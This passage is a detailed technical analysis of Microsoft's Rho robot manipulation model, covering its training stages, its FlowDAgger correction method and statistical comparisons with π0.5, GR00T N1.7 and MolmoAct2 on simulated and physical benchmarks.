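For its three target robots, the team also removed the parts of demonstrations where the operator made a mistake. Developers disagree about whether to do this. Physical Intelligence kept such mistakes when it pretrained π0.5 and removed them later, and for a newer model it kept them but labelled them as errors. Training only on clean recordings teaches fluent movement but gives a model less chance to learn how to recover from mistakes such as a fumbled grasp.

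Other developers rely more on the quantity of data. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* describes a model trained on more than 100,000 hours of real-world manipulation data, about five times the highest estimate of all public robot recordings. Rho's developers had far less, so the choice and order of their data matter more.

Pretraining ran on 48 B200 GPUs, a fifth as many as Microsoft used to train Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B. The team doesn't say how long pretraining took, so the total compute is unknown. Midtraining for the FR3 Duo used eight B200s, and finetuning for one FR3 task used four.

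### Putting different robots into one format

Recordings from different robots need a common format before one model can learn from them. π0 and π0.5 keep each robot's own control values and fill the unused places with zeros. The Rho team instead converted every recording to gripper movements, the format Rho outputs.

The team also put the numbers on a common scale. For each dataset, it mapped the 1st and 99th percentiles of the recorded values to −1 and 1 and cut off anything beyond 1.5 in either direction. It did this separately for every position in the chunk, because a gripper can move much further in a second than in a tenth of a second.

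Suppose a gripper usually stays within one centimetre of its starting point for the first three movements but travels up to ten centimetres by the thirtieth. With a single scale of ten centimetres, an early error of five millimetres would count as 0.05. With separate scales it counts as 0.5, and the penalty is a hundred times larger because training squares the error. Without this adjustment, the model could get the start of every chunk badly wrong with almost no penalty, even though the robot always carries out that part.

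### Questions about images

The team mixed in questions from two public datasets, RoboPoint and RefSpatial, to preserve the backbone's ability to understand language. Most of the questions were about objects and where they are.

Each training update uses either demonstrations or image questions. A demonstration update adjusts the action expert and makes much smaller changes to the parts of the backbone that feed it. A question update adjusts only the backbone, based on how well it predicted the words of the correct answer. Nine out of ten updates use demonstrations. Training also multiplies the error on image questions by 0.02 before making any adjustment, so each question update changes the backbone less.

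Image questions make up a smaller share of the training examples than of the updates. A demonstration update uses 3,072 examples, while a question update uses only 384 because the questions take up more memory. Ten typical updates, nine on demonstrations and one on questions, therefore include 27,648 examples of robot movement and 384 image questions, a ratio of 72 to 1.

Both settings match those in an independent study from the Toyota Research Institute. *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training* (Lin, Arora and colleagues, 2026) compared 89 robot models in 58,000 simulated trials and 2,835 real ones. Using more image questions or giving them more weight made the models worse at familiar tasks, while using too few questions or giving them too little weight reduced the gains on unfamiliar tasks. However, the study's ratio is measured in examples rather than updates,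 so its models processed proportionally far more questions than Rho did.

To measure the effect on Rho, Bagaria and colleagues pretrained one version with image questions and one without, each on about 15 per cent of the robot data. A third version had no robot pretraining and joined Phi-Phy to an untrained action expert. The team then trained all three on the tasks in two simulated benchmarks. The steps in the table are from this later training.

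| Pretraining | RoboEval, 20,000 steps | RoboEval, 40,000 steps | LIBERO, 20,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.2% | 61.0% | 92.4% |
| Robot data only | 55.8% | 65.2% | 94.3% |
| Robot data and image questions | 62.3% | 67.3% | 96.3% |

After 20,000 steps, the image questions account for 6.5 of the 8.1 points that pretraining added on RoboEval. After 40,000 steps, they account for only 2.1 of 6.3 points, a gain that could be chance. So the questions seem mainly to help the model learn new tasks faster, and a user who trains long enough may do almost as well without them. On LIBERO, the questions added about three points on tasks with several stages or varied goals, and a point or less on the others.

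The action expert's learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, mattered at least as much. Doubling it during pretraining cut the final RoboEval score from 67.3 to 63.3 per cent, and halving it cut the score to 64.1. These drops of three to four points suggest that a two-point difference should be interpreted cautiously.

#### Did the questions preserve the backbone's knowledge?

Phi-Phy had already trained on material from both collections before it was joined to the action expert, so the questions probably taught it little new and more likely helped by keeping its old abilities in use. The evidence for this is indirect, because RoboEval and LIBERO measure success at tasks the model has just been trained on, and the team published no test of whether the backbone could still answer questions about images afterwards.

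Lin and colleagues did run such a test, using the same two collections but a different backbone, Google's PaliGemma 2. Before robot training, the backbone scored 32 per cent on GQA, a test of questions about photographs. After training on robot data alone, it scored 0.06 per cent and could no longer produce language. With image questions mixed into the robot data, it scored 58 per cent, close to the 60 per cent scored by a version of PaliGemma 2 tuned to follow instructions.

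The protection was uneven, and the score on the perception part of MME, a broader test of image understanding, still fell from 702 to 88. RoboPoint and RefSpatial are mostly about space and position, so they may do little to protect a VLM's other knowledge. Rho's backbone was probably damaged less to begin with, because its learning rate in pretraining was a twentieth of the one Lin and colleagues used.

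In the Toyota experiments, training on image questions made no measurable difference on familiar tasks. It helped with unfamiliar tasks, altered lighting and backgrounds, and instructions that named objects missing from the robot data. If the same is true of Rho, Microsoft's ablation tested co-training under the conditions where it helps least. Testing the two versions on instructions absent from their training would be more informative.

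### Demonstrations from a simulator

Reinforcement learning can produce demonstrations without a human operator, but it is hard to get started. A simulated arm that moves at random above a table will practically never pick up a peg and push it into a hole, so the program rarely receives the reward it is supposed to learn from. Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, got round this by starting many attempts partway through the task. Their method, OmniReset, which members of the Rho team helped to develop, uses four kinds of starting position:

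- the object is on the table and the gripper is somewhere else;
- the gripper is touching the object or close to it;
- the gripper is already holding the object in the air;
- the object is at or near its goal, for example a peg halfway into its hole.

To create the last kind, the software puts the peg in the hole and then knocks it loose with small random forces. Training draws equally on all four kinds. The program first learns to push in a peg that is already halfway in. Once it can do that, a robot that starts with the peg in the air only has to bring it to the hole. The program works backwards in this way until it can do the whole task, without anyone specifying the order. The reward is also the same for every task. It favours success, a gripper near the object and an object near its goal, and it penalises jerky or unsafe movement.

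The resulting program succeeded in 90 to 95 per cent of simulated attempts at three assembly tasks, but it relied on knowing the exact position of every object, whereas a real robot has only its cameras. Yin and colleagues recorded 80,000 of the program's runs with realistic simulated images and trained a small camera-based network to imitate them. The network was trained without any real demonstrations. On a real arm, it inserted a peg in 85 per cent of trials, screwed in a table leg in 56 per cent and fitted a drawer in 15 per cent. It often needed more than one try, and inserted the peg without dropping and regrasping it in only 22 per cent of trials.

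Microsoft used a similar method for the UR AI Trainer. For midtraining, it added about 36 hours of successful simulated runs to roughly 260 hours of physical demonstrations, so about an eighth of the total was simulated. The simulated runs cover stacking cubes, and placing and inserting objects with the left or right arm. The team varied object colours, camera positions and focal lengths to keep the model from depending on the simulator's appearance. Yin and colleagues had left tasks that need two arms at once as an open problem, and the placement and insertion runs avoid it by using one arm at a time.

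Simulation had a much smaller role here than it reportedly had for Rho-alpha in January. Robotics & Automation News (2026) wrote that Rho-alpha's training relied heavily on synthetic data. The Rho team did not publish a comparison with and without the simulated runs, so it is unknown how much those runs helped the AI Trainer.

### Midtraining on one robot

Midtraining keeps the movement format, the image questions and the backbone's low learning rate, but all the demonstrations come from one kind of robot. The table lists the physical recordings for each kind.

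| Robot | Hours | Task families | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| YAM Box | about 290 | 65 | Winding cables, folding clothes, putting earbuds in their case |
| UR AI Trainer | about 260 | 28 | Packing tools, routing cables, wrapping objects |
| FR3 Duo | about 280 | 19 | Folding towels, pouring, inserting cables into computer ports |

The average is between four and fifteen hours per family, which Bagaria and colleagues say is generally too little to master a long, precise task. The aim is instead to cover most of the positions the arms can reach, and several hundred hours of varied work should do that while the cameras record what each position looks like. About half the YAM Box recordings come from everyday surroundings and half from a laboratory, which adds visual variety.

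Other developers have also ended training with data from a single robot, usually to get a model that needs no further training. *π0.5* (2025) describes a model meant to do household tasks in homes it had not seen before. Microsoft expects users to finetune Rho, and judges midtraining by how much it reduces the number of demonstrations they need.

#### The RoboTwin experiment

The team measured the saving in RoboTwin 2.0, a simulator with demonstrations of 50 tasks. For a robot with two UR5e arms, it midtrained Rho-base on 45 of the tasks, using about 23,000 demonstrations. It held back the other five: hanging up a mug, moving a stapler onto a pad, putting a burger and fries on a tray, handing over a microphone and stacking three bowls. The team then finetuned both Rho-base and the midtrained model on 12.5, 25, 50 or 100 per cent of the 2,750 demonstrations for those five tasks, for 40,000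 steps each time.

The midtrained model needed about half as much data as Rho-base to reach a given success rate, until performance levelled off. With 25 per cent of the demonstrations (about 690), it did as well as Rho-base did with 50 per cent. With 12.5 per cent, or about 70 demonstrations per task, it did 30 per cent better than Rho-base on the same data. The pattern also held in a harder setting, with clutter on the table and changes in lighting, background and table height.

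The experiment shows that earlier training in RoboTwin helps, but not how much of the benefit comes from training on the same robot. The 45 tasks use the same simulator as the five held-out ones, so they share graphics, physics and a method of generating demonstrations. The midtrained model also had 80,000 extra training updates. RoboTwin includes data for four other robots, so the team could have midtrained a second model on one of those and finetuned it on the UR5e. If that model had needed just as little data, the robot's body would have explained little of the reduction in data.

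Midtraining also reduces the total number of demonstrations needed only if many tasks share it. Going from 50 to 25 per cent of the data saves about 140 demonstrations per task, so a laboratory that first had to collect 23,000 demonstrations would need to finetune for more than 160 tasks before it had saved that many. Someone with one of the three supported robots benefits much sooner, because Microsoft has already done the midtraining.

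#### Plug insertion on a real robot

For a physical test, the team took three versions of Rho with different amounts of midtraining and finetuned them on the same plug-insertion demonstrations for the FR3 Duo. The robot succeeded in 18 of 30 trials without midtraining, 23 with one epoch (nominally one pass through the data), and 26 with two. If midtraining made no difference, a gap at least as wide as the one between 18 and 26 would occur by chance about once in 25 experiments. The gain from each epoch alone is too small to be sure of.

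Much of the improvement came when the plug started in an unusual position near the edge of the workspace. Bagaria and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from other tasks how the arms move in places the plug demonstrations never covered. This is plausible, and such transfer between tasks is the purpose of midtraining. But the FR3 Duo's midtraining data also included inserting cables into computer ports, so some of the gain may have come from practice at a closely related skill.

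#### Where the benefit shrinks

In RoboTwin, midtraining helped most with the fewest demonstrations, and its advantage shrank as their number grew. This would be expected if midtraining supplies knowledge that the model could also learn from enough task data. The BusyBox tests on the YAM Box also fit this explanation. The team had about 2,000 demonstrations of tasks that take a person under 15 seconds, and midtrained Rho only matched π0.5. These tests are weaker evidence about midtraining than the RoboTwin result because the team didn't finetune Rho-base on BusyBox.

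The Toyota study offers some independent support for the order of the stages. Lin and colleagues found that data from other robots helped most when they used it before training on the target robot, and added little if they kept it in afterwards. They also finetuned models on three long household tasks, using 200 demonstrations per task. A model that had trained on many other tasks with the same robot did better than one that started from scratch. A model that had also trained on other robots, image questions and written descriptions of movements did better still, completing 90 per cent of the steps on average. Lin and colleagues used only one amount of finetuning data, so they could not test whether the saving in data is about half.

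### Finetuning, and what it may undo

Finetuning drops most of the precautions that protect the backbone in the earlier stages. It uses only demonstrations of the task, with no image questions. It also trains nearly every part of the model at the same learning rate, which is 100 times the backbone's earlier rate.

This probably helps with the task, since the image encoder can adapt to the objects and lighting. But a finetuned Rho may keep little of the general language ability that co-training preserved. In the Toyota experiments, training on robot data alone wiped out the backbone's ability to answer questions, even at one-fifth the learning rate of Rho's FR3 finetuning, though that training ran for four times as many steps.

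This hardly matters for a robot that inserts plugs all day, but it could remove much of the reason for giving a language backbone to a robot that has to respond to varied requests. Lin and colleagues found that their models handled unfamiliar tasks and objects better when image questions were kept through the last phase of main training than when they were dropped after the first. Rho's users could try the same during finetuning, though this would take some extra computing.

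## Learning from human corrections after deployment

A finetuned robot still gets into situations that its demonstrations never covered. In DAgger, a 2011 method whose name is short for "dataset aggregation", the robot runs and an expert supplies the right movement whenever it goes wrong. These corrections become new training examples.

Retraining a whole VLA on those examples has drawbacks. *FlowCorrect* (2026) warns that updating a model on a handful of corrected attempts can be resource-intensive and unreliable, and can damage behaviour that used to work. It adds that many failures are near misses that a small adjustment would fix. Kolobov also told TechTalks in January that a model learning one task from feedback may get worse at tasks it isn't practising. He suggested pooling old and new data and updating the model at intervals.

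For Rho, Microsoft chose to adjust only a small module inside the trained model and leave the rest unchanged. The method comes from *FlowDAgger* (Murray, Chen and colleagues, July 2026). Several members of the Rho team co-wrote the paper.

### Turning a correction into noise

For a given scene, the noise from which Rho's action expert starts determines the action chunk it produces. FlowDAgger replaces the random choice of noise with a small network, the latent policy:

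a = G(o, π(o))

Here *o* is the observation (the camera images, the instruction and the robot's position), π(*o*) is the noise that the latent policy outputs for it, and *G* is the rest of Rho, which turns the observation and the noise into the action chunk *a*. Training changes π and leaves *G* frozen.

The latent policy needs examples of noise, but a person's correction is a movement. On the real robot, an operator who sees a mistake takes over with a 3D mouse. The software then combines the movements from before and after the takeover into a complete chunk. If the operator took over after the sixth of 16 movements, the chunk contains six of the robot's own movements and ten of the operator's. The software then runs the action expert backwards to find the noise that would have produced this chunk.

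Running the process backwards is slightly harder than running it forwards. Going forwards, each of the ten steps subtracts a tenth of the velocity that the expert predicts for the current mixture of noise and movement. To undo a step, the software has to add that amount back, but the expert predicted the velocity from the mixture before the step, which is what the software is trying to find. The software therefore starts with a guess at that mixture and improves it.

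Suppose the predicted velocity is always twice the current number. A forward step turns 1.0 into 1.0 − 0.1 × 2.0 = 0.8. To reverse it, the software first uses the velocity at 0.8 and gets 0.8 + 0.1 × 1.6 = 0.96. It then uses the velocity at 0.96 and gets 0.8 + 0.1 × 1.92 = 0.992. After five rounds, the answer is within 0.0001 of 1.0. With steps of a tenth, the guesses converge if a change in the number changes the velocity by less than ten times as much.

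In tests with π0.5, Murray and colleagues found that five rounds reduced the error in the reconstructed movement about twentyfold compared with a single backward pass. A latent policy trained on the more accurate noise succeeded in 87 per cent of attempts at a simulated assembly task. A policy trained on noise from the single pass succeeded in 59 per cent, which was worse than the 64 per cent π0.5 achieved without corrections. Five rounds took about half a second per chunk on a high-end consumer graphics card, which is fast enough to run while the operator is still working. Bagaria and colleagues also run each recovered noise forwards again and discard it if the result differs too much from the correction.

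The latent policy then learns to predict the recovered noise from the observation. It takes Phi-Phy's output, averaged over all image and word tokens, along with the robot's position, and passes them through three layers of 1,024 units. It has no visual encoder of its own. These dimensions imply five or six million parameters, about a thousandth of Rho's total. Averaging keeps the module small but may blur fine differences between scenes.

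Corrections are rare, and a network trained on them alone would fit those few moments and behave unpredictably elsewhere. In the original FlowDAgger experiments, half of each training batch therefore came from corrections and half from the noise that produced the robot's own successful attempts.

### What corrections can't teach

Since *G* never changes, the robot can still make only movements that the frozen expert can generate for that scene. If operators passed an obstacle on both sides, corrections can teach the robot always to go left, but not to go over the top if the expert has never learned that movement. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that, for a behaviour far outside what the model has learned, their method can recover only the nearest available one.

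*UniSteer* (Lu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) had used much the same backward calculation two months earlier. It proves that if the velocity changes smoothly enough, every possible movement corresponds to exactly one starting noise. In theory, the right noise could make the expert produce any movement, but the noise for a very unfamiliar one may be far outside the range on which the expert trained. Rho keeps every number in the chosen noise between −3 and 3, a range that contains 99.7 per cent of ordinary random draws, so the latent policy can't use extreme values to produce such movements.

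### Results with Rho

Bagaria and colleagues first tested the method in Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for one arm. They trained Rho only briefly on all 50 tasks, to leave room for improvement, and then adapted it separately to six of them, using 50 corrected episodes for each. The corrections came from a program with access to the simulation's exact state. It took over at a random point in each episode and finished the task, whether or not the robot had made a mistake. The table gives the success rates over 100 trials per task.

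| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly | 45% | 78% |
| Pulling with a stick | 58% | 78% |
| Picking an object out of a hole | 22% | 37% |
| Inserting an object by hand | 73% | 86% |
| Hammering | 92% | 100% |
| Basketball | 55% | 61% |
| Average | 57.5% | 73.3% |

The basketball gain could easily be chance, but most of the other gains are too large to be chance. Picking an object out of a hole still failed nearly two-thirds of the time.

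The physical test used the FR3 Duo and real human corrections. The team began with two midtrained versions of Rho, one finetuned on 150 demonstrations of test-tube assembly and the other on 150 of plug insertion. For each task, the team chose ten difficult starting positions, with objects at the edge of the workspace or at unusual angles. An operator supervised 15 more episodes per task. The robot then made three unaided attempts from each position. Successes rose from 9 to 21 out of 30 for the test tubes and from 20 to 28 out of 30 for the plug.

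If the corrections had made no difference, gaps this wide would occur by chance in about 1 in 240 experiments for the test tubes and 1 in 50 for the plug. These odds assume that all 30 attempts were independent, but the attempts shared ten starting positions, so the evidence is slightly weaker than the odds suggest.

The operator gave the corrections from the same ten positions that the team used for the test. The experiment therefore shows that one or two corrected episodes per position can repair a weakness the user has already found, but it provides much less evidence about positions that nobody has corrected. The team also didn't report whether the adapted robot still did as well from ordinary positions, or how FlowDAgger compared with finetuning Rho on 15 normal demonstrations from the difficult positions. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from FlowDAgger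 and how much from having any data where the robot was weak.

### Comparisons with other methods

Murray and colleagues compared FlowDAgger with ordinary finetuning, using π0.5 instead of Rho. They gave each method 50 extra episodes on each of 12 Meta-World tasks. In a separate test of forgetting, they adapted π0.5 to hammering and then tried it on five other tasks it had previously done almost perfectly.

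| Method | What it trains | Average success on 12 tasks | Success on five other tasks after learning to hammer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | Nothing | 53% | 96% |
| Finetuning on new demonstrations | The whole model | 71% | 2% |
| LoRA-DAgger | A small set of added parameters, from corrections | 68% | 30% |
| Residual-DAgger | An adjustment added to each movement, from corrections | 64% | 69% |
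| DSRL | The choice of noise, from rewards | 55% | Not reported |
| FlowDAgger | The choice of noise, from corrections | 78% | 88% |

The last column gives the best reason to leave the model frozen. Finetuning taught π0.5 to hammer nearly as well as FlowDAgger did (80 per cent against 84) but eliminated almost all of its other skills. However, the finetuning was on hammering alone. Mixing in recordings of the other tasks, along the lines Kolobov suggested, would probably have preserved more of them.

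FlowDAgger caused some forgetting too. Success at a pushing task fell from 96 to 56 per cent, although no parameter of π0.5 had changed. The latent policy sets the noise for every scene, and its output can be poor in scenes for which it has no corrections. An operator can undo this kind of forgetting by switching off the latent policy and going back to random noise.

DSRL is the method most similar to FlowDAgger. *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduced the idea of training a small network to choose the noise for a frozen model. The network learns by trial and error from a reward, with no human corrections. Fifty episodes were probably too few to judge DSRL fairly. When Lu and colleagues ran it on a real robot for about an hour per task, average success on four tasks rose from 20 to 55 per cent. Their own method, which combines rewards with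 corrections, reached 90 per cent in the same time. Combining trial and error with human corrections therefore seems to work well, but Rho's experiments used only corrections.

Murray and colleagues tested π0.5 on real robots in eight tasks, with 5 to 20 extra episodes for each. Success averaged 48 per cent before adaptation, 65 per cent after finetuning and 77 per cent after FlowDAgger. Packing a toolbox improved most, from 13 to 80 per cent with ten corrected episodes. Plug insertion improved from 60 to 72 per cent with 20 corrected episodes, a much smaller gain than Rho made from its ten difficult positions. Murray and colleagues write that FlowDAgger beat finetuning on every task except stacking Jenga blocks, but their figures also show a tie at pushing a button. With 30 trials per task, most of the differences on individual tasks are too small to be sure of, though they mostly point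 the same way.

The method also worked on NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 and on a model built from a video generator. Any robot model that generates its movements from noise could have a latent policy. This makes the method useful to many developers, but it also means Rho's ability to learn from corrections is no evidence for a Phi backbone.

### Updating the whole model instead

Physical Intelligence took the opposite approach with π0.6*, a later model in the π0 series. Its training method, Recap, updates the entire model from demonstrations, corrections and the robot's own attempts, good and bad (Amin, Aniceto et al., 2025).

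A person marks each attempt as a success or a failure. A second network then learns to estimate from the camera images how many steps remain in the task. If a stretch of movement lowers that estimate by more than a set threshold, the software labels it "Advantage: positive", and otherwise "Advantage: negative". Human corrections always get the positive label. The robot model trains on all of this data, with the labels in its text input, so it learns to tell good movements from bad ones. When the robot is working, the software always gives the model the positive label.

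Recap needs far more experience than FlowDAgger. For assembling cardboard boxes, each of two rounds used 600 unaided attempts and 360 with human help. When making espresso and folding varied laundry, the model completed more than twice as many tasks per hour as it had before practising on the robot, and it failed about half as often. The robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours straight. In another experiment, a robot trained with Recap learned to stop folding shirts with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts with no human corrections, it succeeded 97 per cent of the time.

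Amin and colleagues doubt that corrections are enough by themselves. An operator who takes over disrupts the robot's work, even expert operators vary in quality, and corrections do little to improve subtler qualities such as speed. They use corrections to fix large mistakes and the robot's own practice to refine the rest. This is a fair criticism of FlowDAgger as Microsoft used it with Rho, since training a latent policy to imitate an operator doesn't train it to be faster than the operator.

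Bagaria and colleagues object that updating a full VLA online takes a lot of computing and may alter abilities it gained in pretraining. The forgetting test with π0.5 supports the second objection, though forgetting matters less to Physical Intelligence, which trained a separate specialist for each skill in these experiments. The computing demand matters most to a small workshop. Murray and colleagues trained FlowDAgger's latent policy in about eight gigabytes of memory, no more than π0.5 needs to run, so one consumer graphics card is enough.

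Nobody has published a direct comparison of the two methods. If a robot nearly always succeeds but fumbles in one corner of the table, a latent policy with 15 corrected episodes is a sensible first try. A factory that wants the same task done faster for months has more reason to do hundreds of practice runs. A third option is to keep the model frozen but let corrections change its movements directly, so the robot isn't limited to movements the model can already produce. Residual-DAgger did this and learned erratically. *BEE* (2026) reports better results from a more careful version that combines corrections with trial and error. This version had the highest success rate of the methods tested on every task.

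### Does Rho learn while it works?

In January, Microsoft aimed to build a robot that improves during deployment, but its video of a person helping with a plug didn't show any learning. The September experiments provide evidence of learning for Rho, because the robot did better when it tried again alone after an operator corrected it.

The experiments don't show a robot that learns continuously on the job. Bagaria and colleagues ran training and evaluation separately, and the model stayed fixed throughout the scored trials. They call the method "online" because the corrections come from the robot's own attempts, and FlowDAgger does let a user alternate between operating the robot and training the latent policy. But each Rho experiment covered one task and one set of corrections. No test followed a robot through weeks of corrections on several tasks, where a latent policy might start to lose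 what it learned earlier. The method also still has a training cycle, though a small one that needs few resources, so it falls short of what Microsoft claims for Rho-alpha on its product page.

Amin and colleagues likewise collect a batch of data, retrain and repeat. *VLRLA* (2026), published in October, matches the January aim more closely. Its model takes a running record of its earlier attempts and their rewards as part of its input and uses that record to choose the next movement, without changing any parameters. The method improved success in simulation and on real robots.

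It also makes sense to keep training separate from use, because a robot that changes after every correction may not behave as it did when someone last checked it. Bagaria and colleagues recommend that users update Rho only under human supervision and evaluate each new version before deploying it.

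## How Rho performed against other open robot models

Bagaria and colleagues compared Rho with three other open-weight models: π0.5 from Physical Intelligence, GR00T N1.7 from NVIDIA, and MolmoAct2, whose training data included 720 hours of recordings from a robot with two YAM arms. They finetuned each model on the tasks before testing it. Rho had the highest overall score in every comparison except one, where it tied with π0.5.

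### How the physical tests worked

The team tested the models in blocks. An operator arranged the robot and the objects, let one model try the task, then restored the same arrangement for the next model. After every model had tried the task, the operator moved on to a new arrangement. The team used 30 arrangements per task on the UR AI Trainer and the FR3 Duo, and 60 per task on the YAM Box.

This method, called parallel A/B evaluation, prevents one model from getting easier arrangements than another. It also makes gradual changes, such as the light shifting over an afternoon, affect all the models about equally.

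An attempt succeeded only if everything was in its final place when time ran out, so a plug that went in and then came loose counted as a failure. Nobody was allowed to help the robot. The team also recorded task progress, which gives partial credit for each completed stage.

Bagaria and colleagues do not say whether the operators knew which model was running, or whether the order of the models varied within a block. Resetting objects by hand can introduce small differences, and the operator decided when to stop a dangerous attempt. These effects are unlikely to explain a 30-point gap, but they could contribute to a five-point gap.

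Microsoft's team also did all the training. It used each rival's recommended settings for BusyBox, and on the FR3 Duo it gave every model 50,000 updates with the same batch size. Training every model equally is reasonable, but it doesn't guarantee that each one performed at its best, and a team usually knows its own model better than anyone else's.

### RoboEval

For the simulation tests, the team finetuned Rho-base, the general model, without first midtraining it on the robot used in the test. On RoboEval, the set of eight two-armed tasks, it succeeded 73.4 per cent of the time, 6.3 percentage points more than π0.5. The table shows success rates in per cent, each over 300 attempts.

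| Task | Rho | π0.5 | MolmoAct2 | GR00T N1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a cube between grippers | 80 | 79 | 86 | 64 |
| Lift a pot | 71 | 72 | 57 | 67 |
| Lift a tray | 99 | 100 | 96 | 96 |
| Close a box | 50 | 53 | 28 | 44 |
| Pick up a book | 85 | 72 | 69 | 63 |
| Turn two valves | 69 | 57 | 60 | 59 |
| Put a book on a shelf | 77 | 61 | 42 | 37 |
| Stack two blocks | 55 | 43 | 47 | 56 |
| Average | 73 | 67 | 61 | 61 |

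Rho did 12 to 16 points better than π0.5 on four tasks and about equally well on the other four. Each model made 2,400 attempts, so luck in testing can't explain Rho's lead.

The team writes that Rho matched the best rival on every task it did not win outright. That is generous for passing the cube, where MolmoAct2 succeeded 86 per cent of the time and Rho 80. If the two were equally good, a gap that wide would occur by chance about once in 20 experiments, so one such gap among eight tasks is not very surprising. "Matched" is defensible if it means that the results don't clearly show which model is better.

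Rho also had the shortest average gripper and joint paths of the models compared. However, π0.5 bumped into its surroundings slightly less often than Rho, and MolmoAct2 had fewer slips and fewer collisions between its own arms.

Rho had an advantage in finetuning, in addition to the team's use of these same tasks to design its action expert. Finetuning used eight noise samples per training example for Rho and MolmoAct2, but only one for the other two models. The difference came from each model's usual training method, but it still gave Rho more training per update than π0.5.

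### LIBERO

On LIBERO, an easier simulated benchmark with four sets of ten tasks, Rho averaged 97.9 per cent. MolmoAct2 averaged 97.2, π0.5 96.9 and GR00T N1.7 96.5. Nearly all of Rho's lead came from LIBERO-Long, the set whose tasks have several stages, where Rho scored 95.9 per cent and the next-best model scored 93.2.

This is the weakest of the comparisons because the rivals' scores come from their developers' own publications, which may have used different protocols. Rho also had extra help beyond ordinary finetuning, as the team then trained its latent policy on corrections from a scripted program.

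A study published in November undermines Rho's lead further. *How Many Demonstrations Does a VLA Need?* (Chand and Villa Floran, 2026) reports that π0.5 reached 98 per cent on LIBERO-Long after finetuning on all of that set's demonstrations, compared with 92.4 in Microsoft's table. Chand and Villa Floran trained a separate model for each set of tasks and reported the best of several saved versions, both of which tend to raise a score, whereas Rho used one model for all four sets. Even so, Rho's overall lead of one point means little when π0.5's score on the decisive set can differ by more than five points between laboratories.

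Bagaria and colleagues also publish two different averages for Rho. Their main comparison gives 97.9 per cent, but their discussion of the action expert gives 98.3 for the finished model after the same 40,000 finetuning updates, without mentioning corrections. If both figures are right, the corrections did not help and may have done slight harm, so the complaint about extra help would be much weaker. The 98.3 may instead be a copying error, since it is also Rho's score on LIBERO-Spatial, one of the four sets. The text doesn't show which explanation is correct. The 0.4-point difference could easily be chance, and either figure puts Rho among several models that score close to the benchmark's maximum.

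### Results on real robots

The physical comparisons started with the midtrained versions of Rho and the general pretrained versions of the other models. All the models then trained on the same demonstrations of each task. The scores are success rates in per cent.

| Robot and task | Demonstrations | Attempts per model | Rho | π0.5 | GR00T N1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YAM Box: BusyBox | about 2,000 | 60 | 90.0 | 90.0 | lower |
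| UR AI Trainer: packing a toolbox | about 150 | 30 | 46.7 | 20.0 | 16.7 |
| UR AI Trainer: putting away electronics | about 160 | 30 | 60.0 | 40.0 | 13.3 |
| FR3 Duo: average of five tasks | about 550 in total | 150 | 80.0 | 46.7 | 50.0 |

To pack the toolbox, the robot had to lift a tray of tools with both arms, fit it into the box without spilling anything, close the lid and fasten the latch. If the tray was slightly out of line, the lid would not close. In the electronics task, it had to put two parts, each about four centimetres long, into the only two empty compartments of a tray. The FR3 Duo moved a plug from one power strip to another, stacked and unstacked tumblers, and put corked test tubes into a rack and took them out.

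MolmoAct2 took part only on the YAM Box, where it did worse than Rho.

#### How much 30 attempts can establish

In 30 attempts each, Rho packed the toolbox 14 times and π0.5 packed it six times. That many attempts give only a rough estimate of a success rate. The 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of true success rates reasonably compatible with the result, is 30 to 64 per cent for Rho and 10 to 37 per cent for π0.5. For the difference between them, the interval is about 3 to 47 percentage points.

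Rho is probably better than π0.5 at packing the toolbox, but its advantage could be slight or very large. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least as large as the one observed would occur by chance in about one in 19 experiments. On the electronics task, Rho succeeded 18 times and π0.5 12 times. A gap at least that large would occur by chance in about one in five experiments, so this result alone is weak evidence about which model is better. For the two tasks pooled, the figure is about one in 60.

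These calculations treat the models' attempts as independent, although the models shared starting arrangements. Comparing the models on each arrangement might give a more precise answer, but Bagaria and colleagues publish only the totals.

The FR3 Duo results are much firmer because each model made 150 attempts. Rho led GR00T N1.7, the better rival there, by 30 points, with an interval from about 19 to 40, and had the highest success rate on each of the five tasks. Chance in testing is not a plausible explanation for this lead. However, the five tasks came from only three sets of demonstrations, and the team does not report finetuning any model more than once on the same set, so a lucky or unlucky training run could have shifted several scores together.

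Even the best model was unreliable on the harder tasks. Rho failed in more than half of its attempts to pack the toolbox. On the FR3 Duo, it stacked the tumblers in 70 per cent of attempts and racked the test tubes in 63 per cent.

#### Where the attempts failed

The gap between Rho and π0.5 on the electronics task nearly disappears when partial credit is counted, with Rho completing 82.5 per cent of the stages and π0.5 80.8 per cent. When π0.5 failed, it usually reached the last placement and then missed the compartment, while Rho more often failed to pick a part up. Failed attempts by π0.5 completed about 68 per cent of the stages on average, compared with 56 per cent for Rho. Someone willing to fix a last misplaced part by hand might find the two equally useful.

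Bagaria and colleagues suggest that many of Rho's failures on the FR3 Duo came late, during alignment or placement. Their figures fit this fairly well for stacking tumblers, where Rho's failed attempts had completed about half the stages, but less well for the test tubes. Rho succeeded in 19 of 30 test-tube attempts and completed 75 per cent of all stages. The 11 failed attempts must therefore have completed less than a third of their stages on average, so many of them evidently went wrong early.

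All three models did worse at stacking than unstacking, and worse at racking than unracking. Rho's largest leads were on the harder tasks, where it beat the better of its two rivals by 33 points in stacking the tumblers and 30 in racking the test tubes. Taking objects apart leaves more room for error once they have separated, so a better model has less of an advantage.

### Why the lead disappeared on BusyBox

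Rho and π0.5 each succeeded in 54 of 60 attempts on BusyBox. A true difference of up to about 11 percentage points either way would be compatible with this result, but there is no sign of the large lead found on the other two robots.

Bagaria and colleagues attribute this to the amount of data. About 2,000 demonstrations of short tasks were enough for a good model to learn them well without special preparation, whereas a model given 150 demonstrations of a long task relies heavily on its earlier training. Chand and Villa Floran found a similar convergence when they varied only the amount of data. With 25 demonstrations spread over the ten LIBERO-Spatial tasks, π0.5 succeeded 75.0 per cent of the time and GR00T N1.7 27.5 per cent. With all 432 demonstrations, both reached between 97 and 99 per cent, so models that tie after training on plenty of data may still differ in how fast they learn.

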